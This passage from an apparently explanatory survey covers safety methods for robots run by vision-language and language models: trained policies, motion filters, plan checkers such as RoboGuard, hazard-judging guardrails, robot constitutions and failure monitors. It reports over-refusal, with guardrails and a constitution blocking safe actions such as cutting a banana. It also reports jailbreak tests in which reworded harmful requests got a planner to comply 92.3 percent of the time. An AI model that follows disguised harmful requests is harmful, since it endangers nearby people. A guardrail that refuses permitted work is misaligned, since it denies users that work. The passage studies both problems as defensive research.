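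| Setting | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 22%, cost 2.7 | 18%, cost 1.3 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 34%, cost 14.6 | 38%, cost 12.1 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Home robot finding a target | 59%, cost 1.8 | 24%, cost 1.2 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Home robot fetching an object | 34%, cost 9.0 | 18%, cost 6.3 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34%, cost 13.4 | 29%, cost 6.8 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

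The filter had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five settings but succeeded less often in four of them. In the home search, it succeeded less than half as often as SafeVLA, so it probably left many searches unfinished.

Tayal and Nambi's own method, ShieldVLA, did better than SafeVLA on both measures in every test, without any filter during operation. It builds the idea of a safe set into the training. A second network estimates from the images whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Training rewards only progress on the task while the robot can, and only a return to safety once it can't. SafeVLA weighs reward against cost even when no danger is nearby. But ShieldVLA still had a cost of 5.5 per run when fetching an object, and nobody has yet tested it on a real robot.

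Another weakness of safety training is that the robot learns from collisions, which break things. *SafeDojo* (2026) addresses this by training the policy in a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. The experiments compare it with AEGIS and SafeVLA, with all three methods built on the same VLA. When obstacles were near the target, as in training, SafeDojo finished without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best competitor. When obstacles were in the arm's path, which they never were in training, it was only about level with the best method that doesn't use a world model. On a real Franka arm, it had the best average results across five tasks.

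Fan and colleagues used a much simpler training method. They collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5, each with one safe run and one unsafe run, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average, while task success fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

Filters have improved as well. π0.5 generates a short sequence of movements by refining random noise in ten steps. AEGIS corrects the finished movements one at a time. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a filter that checks and corrects the whole predicted path after each refinement step, so the model can adapt the rest of the movement to the correction. With this filter, 82.8 percent of runs in SafeLIBERO were free of collisions and 81.6 percent completed the task, compared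 with 77.9 and 68.1 percent for AEGIS.

The comparison isn't quite fair. English and colleagues take the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator, while their figures for AEGIS match the original ones, for which AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras. The new method's five-point lead in collisions may therefore come from better information. That probably doesn't explain the much larger gap in long tasks, where the new method completed 77 percent and AEGIS 44 percent. This gap suggests that late corrections do disrupt the policy.

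Even with exact obstacle positions, 17 percent of the runs included a collision, so perception errors cannot be the only cause. The barriers still protect only the gripper, and the simplified shapes leave too little clearance around some objects.

### The case for separate guardrails

In a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kim and colleagues argue that neither a safely trained model nor a single filter is enough. They divide robot safety into three dimensions.

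**Action safety** means that the movement stays within physical limits, such as joint limits, safe contact forces and a minimum distance from obstacles.

**Decision safety** means the action makes sense in context. A robot that pours coffee too fast may stay within all its joint limits and still scald someone.

**Human-centred safety** means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. A robot that never touches anyone can still startle people, or lead them to trust it too much.

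AEGIS covers only action safety, and only for one obstacle and the gripper. SafeVLA also covers a little of decision safety, because its constraints rule out touching dangerous equipment. Neither experiment included a survey of how people experienced the robot. The closest measure is SafeVLA's count of pointless movements, such as spinning on the spot, which was 0.24 per run, compared with 5.4 for FLaRe.

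Kim and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on the model alone for safety. The most important is that nothing then checks the model's outputs before they reach the motors. A safety-trained VLA may make fewer mistakes, but the robot carries out the ones that remain. Training also optimizes average performance, while the worst accidents are rare and almost absent from the data. And the robot will encounter objects, rooms and people that differ from those in the training data.

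Their other main reason is that engineers can test and update a separate layer by itself. If a factory lowers its speed limit from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s, an engineer changes one number in the filter. A model like SafeVLA would need to be retrained and then retested. Its training took 15 to 25 million simulated steps for each of the original tasks.

The experiments support the first part of this argument. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA both leave violations that nothing stops, and a change of colours alone raised SafeVLA's cost by 70 percent in the fetching task. But the experiments don't show that separate guardrails are necessary, which is the claim in the position paper's title, because a future model might make so few mistakes that a filter would add nothing.

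But it would be difficult to prove that a model is that good. To be 95 percent confident that it causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, engineers would need about 30,000 test runs without any harm, under conditions that match real use. They would also have to repeat the test after every retraining. Engineers can check a barrier calculation mathematically instead, although they still need to test its sensors. The difficulty of proving a model safe is a better argument for separate guardrails than the claim that training can never be enough.

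### What a filter can't solve

One objection to motion filters is that they don't account for what the robot is doing. Kim and colleagues agree, so they pair these filters with a decision gate. AEGIS partly avoids the problem by using a vision-language model to distinguish targets from obstacles. But the model identifies only one obstacle, so if a wine glass stands next to the milk carton, one of them is unprotected. AEGIS also wouldn't stop the arm from carrying a full cup past the carton at a tilt of 30 degrees. Training can discourage anything that a simulator can measure, including tilted cups and slipping objects.

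Perception errors also affect filters. AEGIS and the VLA it protects rely on the same view of the scene, so glare or a transparent object could cause errors in both. Additional sensors would help, and Kim and colleagues propose that the monitor also send the filter information about where the uncertainty lies. If a depth camera can be wrong by 3 cm along its line of sight but only by 0.5 cm sideways, the filter can stretch the obstacle's ellipsoid by 3 cm along that line alone, which leaves the arm most of its room to move.

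Filters can stop a robot from completing its task, and this is the objection to them with the most experimental support. AEGIS lowered success in the long tasks in which the gripper turns, and VisionCBF usually finished fewer tasks than SafeVLA. Owners also have a reason to switch off a guardrail that often makes their robot fail.

Training could reduce this problem. Hu and colleagues suggest training the model on the unfamiliar positions that the filter puts the robot in, so that the model learns to continue from them. The model could also learn to stop proposing actions that the filter keeps rejecting. Some researchers already combine training and filtering. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) adds safety and task-feasibility checks to SafeVLA models, with and without safety training, when they choose an action.

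Combining safety training with an action filter helps less if both miss the same hazards. In the SafeLIBERO test without turning, the AEGIS filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 81 to 22 percent, a cut of 73 percent. If a safety-trained model collided in 20 percent of runs and the filter again cut that share by 73 percent, about 5 percent of runs would still include a collision. The actual share could be much higher, because the collisions left after training may involve objects that are hard to see, which a camera-based filter would also tend to miss.

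## Checking a robot's plan before it moves

A filter that prevents collisions won't stop a robot from parking in front of a fire exit, because the robot can do that without touching anything. A guardrail that checks the robot's plan can catch the mistake before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) describes RoboGuard, which was built at the University of Pennsylvania to check the plans of robots directed by a large language model.

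### From a general rule to a formula

The planner in these robots writes a list of commands from a fixed set. For example, `goto` sends the robot to a region, and `inspect` makes it examine an object. Before the robot operates, a designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules and a description of these commands. The main tests used three rules: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas.

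No program can check "don't harm anyone" directly, because the rule doesn't specify a place or a command. RoboGuard uses a second language model to translate the rule into restrictions on specific places and commands. This model receives the rules and the robot's current map but never the user's request, so nothing in the request can affect the translation. The map is a scene graph, a network whose nodes are regions and objects. Its links show which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object.

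The model works through the rules one at a time, writes out its reasoning, and produces formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. G means "always", F "eventually", X "in the next step" and U "until". An exclamation mark means "not".

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `G(!goto(dock_2))` | The robot never goes to the dock |
| `G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1)))` | After going to the doorway, the robot leaves it at some point |
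| `G(goto(doorway_1) → X(!goto(doorway_1)))` | After going to the doorway, the robot leaves it in the next step |
| `!goto(lab_4) U clarify(lab_4)` | The robot stays out of the lab until it has asked about it |

Small differences between formulas matter. In one of the paper's examples, the model generates an explanation that the robot must leave a doorway immediately to avoid blocking it, but the formula it generates is the second one in the table. A robot that blocks the doorway for an hour and then drives on satisfies that formula.

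### One rule, from sentence to repaired plan

Suppose someone asks a robot to check the fire extinguishers in a building, and the rule is never to enter a zone where people are present. The map shows a person in a loading dock called `dock_2`. The second language model finds the link between the person and the dock and writes `G(!goto(dock_2))`. Meanwhile, the planner has proposed six steps:

1. `goto(corridor_1)`
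2. `inspect(extinguisher_1)`
3. `goto(dock_2)`
4. `inspect(extinguisher_2)`
5. `goto(office_3)`
6. `inspect(extinguisher_3)`

An ordinary program then checks the plan against the formula. It converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them. This automaton has two states, "rule kept" and "rule broken". The program starts in "rule kept" and goes through the plan step by step. Step 3 moves the automaton to "rule broken", and no later step moves it back, so the plan fails the check.

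The smallest repair removes only steps 3 and 4, so the robot still checks two of the three extinguishers. RoboGuard builds on an older synthesis method that searches for this kind of plan, which satisfies the safety formula and gives up as little of the request as possible. But the algorithm in the paper is simpler. It passes an acceptable plan unchanged and replaces an unacceptable one with the safety formula alone. The robot then follows the safety rule but has no plan for checking the extinguishers, unless the planner proposes the four-step version and RoboGuard passes it.

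Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. They don't prove that the formulas fully express the rule, and here one formula isn't enough. The `inspect` command also drives the robot to the object, so a plan that skips step 3 but keeps step 4 would satisfy the formula and still take the robot into the dock. The model has to write a second formula that rules out `inspect(extinguisher_2)`.

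The route can also break the rule, because `goto` takes the most efficient path, which may lead through the dock on the way to the office. The dock isn't in the repaired plan, so the plan would pass the check. Only the robot's navigation software or a motion filter could then keep the robot away from the person.

### How well RoboGuard worked

People can word a request so that a language model carries out something it would normally refuse. Ravichandran and colleagues used such requests as their hardest test. They wrote 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, and ran each one on three kinds of simulated map, for 210 runs per test. Without RoboGuard, the planner complied with 1.3 percent of the requests when they were stated openly and 92.3 percent when they were reworded. With RoboGuard, it complied with 2.3 percent of the reworded requests, or about five runs. That rose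 to 5.2 percent when the researchers tailored the requests to RoboGuard's formulas and map.

The remaining failures occurred because the second model had written the wrong formulas or too few. To write the right ones, it has to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Removing written reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans in the office-building maps from 4.3 to 12.8 percent.

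The team also tested a real wheeled robot with 35 reworded requests. The robot complied with all of them without RoboGuard and with none when RoboGuard was running. With only 35 runs, though, RoboGuard's true failure rate could still be as high as about 8 percent.

The robot completed all the safe tasks both with and without RoboGuard. However, the team used only ten safe requests per setting, such as counting chairs or finding a place to sit, and none required the robot to approach a person. A formula that bars the robot from every region with a person in it would also stop it from delivering a parcel to someone.

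The designer can change the rules to fit the job. For a simulated rescue robot, the team replaced the three rules with two: don't obstruct first responders, and avoid hazardous areas. The robot could then go to injured people. It still completed every safe task, and its compliance with reworded harmful requests fell from 97.5 to 2.5 percent.

Each check takes one query to the language model and about 4,330 tokens, the word fragments the model processes. That is a modest amount of computation for a robot that replans only occasionally. The paper doesn't give the delay in seconds, which matters more when the robot is already moving.

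### Judging household danger from a picture

RoboGuard's map lists objects by name, and the name "bowl" doesn't indicate that the bowl is metal and about to go into a microwave. Several teams have therefore built guardrails that check the camera image together with the next action.

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a plant above a power strip. Watering the plant is dangerous, but the robot can safely move the strip away and then water the plant. A guardrail that raises an alarm whenever it detects a power strip would also stop the robot from moving the strip to safety.

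Their training set contains 15,100 image-action pairs, split about evenly between safe and risky. An image generator produced the pictures from 2,400 danger scenarios written by people and a language model. For each scenario, the team varied the hazard and the action separately, as in the plant example. They then trained two small vision-language models on these pairs.

The test set consists of 329 real photos, mostly taken in homes. The larger EMBGuard model judged 54.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 58.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. Both scores are poor, although Choi and colleagues call EMBGuard's competitive. Since 179 of the photos show a risky action, a program that always answered "risky" would score 54.4 percent. Four people who judged a sample of 40 photos were right 85.6 percent of the time.

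On 563 generated images that the team kept out of training, EMBGuard scored 71.2 percent and Gemini scored 61.4 percent. Always answering "risky" would score 63.8 percent. The model clearly learned something from training, but much of it didn't carry over to real photos.

### Why general models block safe actions

Overall accuracy hides a large difference in the kinds of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 83.3 percent of safe cases. If that figure refers to the 329 photos, Gemini caught about 93 percent of the dangers, but mainly because it flagged almost everything.

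Choi and colleagues found that general models predict conspicuous risks such as fire, electric shock, slipping and cuts too often. They miss crushing, contamination and toxic chemicals, which take some reasoning about cause and effect to identify. A power strip or a knife in the picture is often enough to trigger an alarm, even if the robot is about to put it somewhere safe, so the guardrail blocks the action that would remove the danger.

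The same thing happened in simulated household tasks with several steps. Gemini detected 88.2 percent of the risky steps, but only 22.2 percent of its alarms were correct, so a robot that stopped for every alarm would stop needlessly almost four times out of five.

EMBGuard raises fewer false alarms than the general models, but as a result it misses dangers in the real photos. At 54.3 percent accuracy, a model that passed half of the 150 safe photos would have caught only about 104 of the 179 risky ones.

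A robot also needs to identify what the danger is. When a planner received the correct type of risk and the correct hazard, it chose a suitable countermeasure 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent when both were wrong. EMBGuard's larger model identified the right hazard in only 14.6 percent of the risky photos it had flagged, so its warnings would often lead the planner to address the wrong hazard.

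### Locating the hazard first

*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), developed mainly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, tries to reduce false alarms by making the model locate the relevant objects before it judges whether an action is safe. The model first draws a box around the object the robot will handle, then draws boxes around anything nearby that could make the action dangerous.

The training set has 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes. The team started from real photos of rooms and used an image editor to add or replace objects. In one pair of scenes, the instruction is to heat food in the microwave, and the bowl is metal in one picture and ceramic in the other. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for giving the correct verdict and putting boxes in the right place.

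The test set contains 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes.

| Model | Dangers spotted | Dangers correctly described | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, HomeGuard's starting point | 67.6% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 39.4% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| HomeGuard 4B, no reward for boxes | 91.0% | 51.0% | 42.4% |
| HomeGuard 4B | 90.0% | 63.7% | 22.0% |
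| HomeGuard 8B | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

Without the reward for accurate boxes, the 4B model spotted just as many dangers but refused almost twice as many safe actions. This supports the EMBGuard paper's explanation, because a model that has to point to the hazard can't rely as much on a general impression that the scene looks dangerous.

HomeGuard's training and test scenes came from the same editing process, so its test results are probably better than they would be on unfamiliar images. On SafeAgentBench, an outside benchmark with simulator images, the 8B model spotted 80.8 percent of the dangers but refused 30.7 percent of the safe actions, more than twice the share it refused in HomeGuard's own test.

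The warnings raised the share of simulated household tasks that a planner completed safely from 29.5 to 45.7 percent. More than half still failed or were unsafe.

### Safety logic that runs as code

*RoboSafe* (2025) needs no special training. It uses a general vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to examine the scene and write safety conditions as short pieces of code, which a Python program then runs. The system starts with eight examples in memory, each pairing a written reason with a condition in code. It retrieves the most similar examples for each new action and adds new ones as it works.

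RoboSafe checks in two directions. Looking ahead, it tests whether the next action is dangerous in the current scene, such as turning on a microwave with a fork inside, and blocks the action if so. Looking back, it compares the robot's recent actions with three kinds of rule about order:

- One action must come before another, such as taking the fork out before switching on the microwave.
- An action must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on.
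- An action must follow immediately.

If the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then lets the original plan continue, whereas a refusal would end the task.

The tests used SafeAgentBench tasks in a simulated home, with three planning programs built on GPT-4o. The table gives the averages.

| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
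|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec, with fixed rules | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe, which has a model judge every action | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

RoboSafe blocked the most hazards and lowered the completion of safe tasks by only 7.2 percentage points. ThinkSafe blocked nearly as many hazards but made the robot almost useless. In HomeGuard's test, however, ThinkSafe refused only 15.3 percent of safe actions. The two tests used different models and images, but part of the gap probably comes from the number of steps. If a guardrail wrongly refuses 15 percent of actions and the errors are independent, only about 20 percent of ten-step tasks will run without an interruption. At HomeGuard's own refusal rate of 13.1 percent, only about a quarter will. A refusal rate that seems tolerable for single images can therefore be far too high for tasks with many steps.

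Long tasks with rules about order remain difficult. RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10 to 36.7 percent, so almost two thirds still broke a rule or failed in some other way. The paper also shows RoboSafe stopping a small physical robot arm during two dangerous tasks, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. The reported time of 0.15 seconds per action, compared with 0.13 without a guardrail, seems too short to include a query to a large vision-language model. It probably covers only running the finished code.

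### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind has tried to use data to work out which actions these guardrails should refuse, and to write the answer as rules in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a robot constitution, a list of rules that the model receives at the start of every prompt, such as "I should avoid harming living things".

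The process for writing the rules began with ordinary pictures from robots' cameras. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the picture to show it. The vision-language model then proposed good and bad actions for the new scene and a rule against the bad ones. Another step merged thousands of these rules and dropped those that repeated or contradicted earlier ones.

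A language model can also amend the rules automatically. It generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover that case, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases. For example, Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. A surgical robot that followed this law literally couldn't make an incision, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

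The ASIMOV benchmark measures how often a model's verdict on an instruction matches that of human judges. Its questions come from the altered pictures, US hospital records of injuries, and invented dilemmas. The best constitution, or set of written rules, scored 84.3 percent, averaged over two tests. In the normal test, the model agreed with people 83.6 percent of the time without rules and 87.7 percent with the best constitution. In the other test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad, and it scored 33.6 percent without rules and 80.9 percent with the best constitution. Part of the gap arises because the model without rules answered a slightly different question. Even so, written rules seem to help a lot when a model's judgement has been corrupted but only a little when it is sound.

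The best constitution has 128 rules and about 298,000 characters, which is too long for most people to review and slow for a robot to process. A version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters scored 82.3 percent, so most of the extra length added very little to the score. Amendments don't always help. Ten rounds of them lowered the score of Asimov's original three laws from 75.1 percent to 67.7 percent.

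A model can also take written rules too literally. In a live demonstration, the model correctly refused to let someone use a knife on a hand, but it also refused to let a person cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution works only together with common sense, and they say theirs are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees. The strongest argument for written rules is that people can read and edit them. A factory can add a rule that the robot must freeze when people are near, while a hospital, where robots have to work close to people, can leave it out.

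### The latest ASIMOV scores

Later versions of the benchmark test more of what a robot has to do. ASIMOV-2.0 adds video and questions about physical limits. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give examples in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, including whether a box is too heavy to lift and whether to hand a child a hot cup of coffee. In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a robot's reasoning model handles uncertainty. According to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, it tests whether the robot refuses a risky action or asks a person for help.

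The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026 and measures how well a model resists disguised harmful requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) gives a score of 99.5 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that oversees the robot's decisions, and 82 percent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, gives scores of 98.8 and 73.5 percent on 1,500 prompts. The scores may differ because the reports refer to different parts of the benchmark or different ways of scoring it, but both show a large improvement. With 1,500 prompts, the new model would have failed on about 8 by the first figure and 18 by the second.

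Neither report gives the rate of needless refusals, so the scores are hard to interpret.

Google DeepMind released the benchmark with Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that also checks its reasoning for dangers while the robot is moving. Infobae reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33 percent near obstacles and 43 percent near people. The starting rates are missing here too. If the gain is relative, 43 percent could mean going from 60 to 86 percent or from 20 to 29 percent.

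### What the plan leaves out

Even a plan that passes every check can lead to an injury, because it doesn't specify how the robot will carry out each step, including how much force it will use. The step "put the cup on the table" could mean setting the cup down gently or pressing it onto someone's fingers with more than the 140 N that the industrial standard permits for a clamped hand. RoboGuard's formulas contain commands and places but no forces, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable where the physics of the movement is critical. Choi and colleagues left collisions out of EMBGuard because they consider them a matter for the robot's motion planning. That division of labour is reasonable, but a robot with a plan check still needs force limits and a motion filter.

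Timing is another weakness of these checks, partly because they count steps instead of seconds. RoboSafe's rule about turning off the stove within two steps allows a few seconds if the steps are short, but much longer if one of them is waiting for food to cook. The checks also take time to run, so a verdict that was correct for the image may be wrong by the time the robot moves. HomeGuard's 8B model takes about ten seconds per image, long enough for someone walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 16 m. EMBGuard's larger model takes 0.72 seconds, in which the same person covers 1.2 m.

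The third gap is that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, which Ravichandran and colleagues list as the first limitation of their method. If the person in the loading dock walks to the office before the robot updates its map, RoboGuard's formula keeps the robot out of the empty dock and lets it drive into the office where the person is now.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, the Pennsylvania team's follow-up, which works without a prepared map. While the robot drives, a vision-language model uses the camera image to write new rules, such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign or not passing between two traffic cones. Another program marks these areas on a grid of the floor, and a control barrier function filters the robot's motion to keep it out of them.

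CORE behaved correctly in 95 percent of 60 simulated runs, half of which had a goal that would lead the robot into a forbidden area. It prevented 93.3 percent of the unsafe movements. A version that wrote all its rules before setting off prevented 16.6 percent, and a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none. This is good evidence for checking again while the robot is driving.

Two of CORE's simulated runs failed because the vision-language model recognised the hazard too late. The model takes 4.1 seconds to answer on a powerful graphics card, and in that time a robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels 4.9 m. On a real four-legged robot, 26 of 30 runs succeeded. One of the four failures came from an overly cautious rule, and in the other three the system overlooked a hazard or marked it in the wrong place.

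Poor camera images make robots less safe. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes tests by Robocurve in which robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27 percent of trials, and in 88 percent when the researchers blurred the camera images. The article doesn't name the models or give the number of trials, so the exact figures may not apply to other robots.

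Google DeepMind's models can detect a person who enters the robot's working area and stop the robot, which should help when the map is out of date. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. It also depends on the cameras, so it won't stop the robot for a person who isn't in view.

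## Predicting when a learned robot policy will fail

A robot can fail to carry out a plan that passed every check. Its gripper may close beside a lid instead of on it, or its arm may freeze halfway to a shelf. A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so the robot can stop, back up or call a person.

Predicting failure matters most when a robot gets an unfamiliar task. According to *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for VLAs, models at the time had success rates of 80 to 90 percent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent on new ones.

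### A failure score from the policy's own features

Most earlier detectors covered a single task. Many learned what successful runs look like and treated any departure as a failure. That approach doesn't suit a robot that takes spoken instructions, because it would treat every new task as a failure. Other detectors draw several candidate movements from the policy and measure how much they differ, but drawing ten candidates instead of one made π0-FAST, a predecessor of the π0.5 model, 2.2 times slower.

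SAFE uses the VLA's features, the numbers in the last layer that the network converts into a movement. They summarise the camera image, the instruction and the arm's position. In simulated runs of π0-FAST, the features of failing runs ended up in the same region whatever the task. In one run, the features moved there when the robot dropped a pot.

A small network g converts the features e at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and SAFE adds these numbers up over the run:

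s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The function σ maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the result is 0.02 per step while the run goes well and 0.6 per step after the pot falls. If the pot falls after 50 steps, the score is 1 at that point and 7 ten steps later. A second version of SAFE uses a network with a memory of earlier steps. Both versions add less than a millisecond per step.

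Training needs only one label per run, success or failure, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong. Training raises the score at every step of a failed run and lowers it at every step of a successful one. The first steps of both kinds of run often look alike but get opposite labels, so the network learns to raise the score mainly where the runs differ.

### Results on familiar and new tasks

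The table shows how often a randomly chosen failed run got a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Policy and setting | Tasks used to train the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| π0, simulation | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| A reproduction of π0, second simulator | 89.5% | 84.8% |
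| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |

The features contain information that the policy's action probabilities lack. The best measure based on OpenVLA's action probabilities reached only 53.8 percent on new tasks, close to the chance-level result that Godwin found for the same model.

One simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would have scored 100 percent. To make the test fair, the team compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

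The result on a real arm matters most but is also the weakest. The team recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. On those three, SAFE scored 64.2 percent, only slightly better than the 60.3 percent of a much simpler method, which measures whether the current features are closer to those of past failures or past successes. Both scores varied by about five points depending on which tasks the team kept out, so SAFE's lead may be due to chance.

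*SAFE* also compares the alarm times with the moments when a person watching the video would have stepped in. With π0-FAST in simulation, the detector flagged 40 percent of the failures right after the first step. That is too early to be a response to a mistake, so the detector has probably learned which starting situations the policy usually fails in. This is useful for deciding whether to begin at all. In the paper's examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper, which is early enough if the object is a sponge but too late if it is a cup of hot tea.

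SAFE predicts whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt. For example, the completed but unsafe runs that Fan and colleagues found would count as successes in SAFE's training.

### Setting the alarm threshold from past successes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the score at which the alarm goes off. For example, engineers could record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs not used to train the detector. For a false-alarm target of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th lowest of these scores.

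A new successful run brings the total to 100. If it took place under the same conditions as the others, its peak is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5 percent. With n past runs and a target α, the threshold is the past peak whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The argument works for any detector, however accurate it is.

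A robot that completes 100 comparable successful runs a day will therefore raise at most about five false alarms a day on average. That average also covers different possible batches of 99 past runs, and any one batch can be unrepresentative. For a single batch, the long-run false-alarm rate will usually be between 2 and 9 percent. With 999 past runs, it will usually be between about 4 and 6 percent.

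SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the run because its score tends to rise with time. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of past successful runs plus a margin. The margin is wide enough to keep a chosen share of successful runs below the threshold from start to finish.

The method limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would also keep false alarms at 5 percent, and it would catch only about 5 percent of the failures. Limiting misses requires calibrating on dangerous cases instead, as Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) do in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They used 598 recorded hazards and a target miss rate of 2 percent, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score. A new hazard then has a less than 2 percent chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through. But this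 doesn't limit how many safe actions the filter refuses, so whether the robot is usable still depends on the quality of the detector.

### When new runs stop resembling old ones

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new runs together would make no statistical difference. Distribution shift violates this assumption. If a factory changes its lighting and every score rises a little, the old threshold might fall at the 70th percentile instead of the 95th, and the robot would raise 30 false alarms a day. A shift that lowers the scores is more dangerous, because the robot misses failures and the lack of alarms looks like good performance.

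A failure detector's thresholds may not hold when the robot is given new tasks. SAFE set its thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, and false alarms exceeded the 5 percent target on three of the five benchmarks. The 5 percent rate therefore applies only to the familiar tasks, and an operator should check it again for each new kind of work. Retraining the policy changes its features, so the detector needs retraining as well.

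### Filters that predict a spill

SAFE only scores the run as a whole, but a latent safety filter tests each proposed movement and can replace it. Unlike the barrier filters for obstacles, it does not need a distance to the hazard, so it suits hazards such as spilling sweets from an open bag, where there is no distance to measure.

The filter relies on a world model, which compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how z will change after a given movement. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on 1,300 recorded runs with an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 runs the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled some Skittles. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a second network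 to learn a function ℓ(z) that is negative for the latent states of those images.

By the time a spill is visible, it is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore needs a value V that becomes negative as soon as a spill is unavoidable:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over all movements of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted state after a movement. The formula rates each state by the worst moment on the best path from it. A negative V means that even the best path ends in a spill, so the safe set ends where V becomes negative. A network learns V by trial and error inside the world model's predictions, without spilling more sweets. In a simulated test with toppling blocks, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while ℓ became negative at step 28, when they had fallen.

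On the real arm, the filter checks the predicted next state 15 times per second. If V is above a small margin, the movement goes ahead. Otherwise, a learned safety policy takes over. Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter with a policy that had learned, from demonstrations with a sealed bag, to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The samples are small, but chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 3 percent of the time. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

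The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image network recognised the similar bags but the world model still predicted the motion of a Skittles bag.

A new kind of hazard normally requires training a new V. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains one filter for many possible hazards, and the user selects a hazard during operation by supplying an image of what the robot should avoid.

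### Steering away from unfamiliar situations

A world model can also predict a safe outcome for a danger that was missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car and a forbidden zone that the car never entered during training. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the zone, its predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

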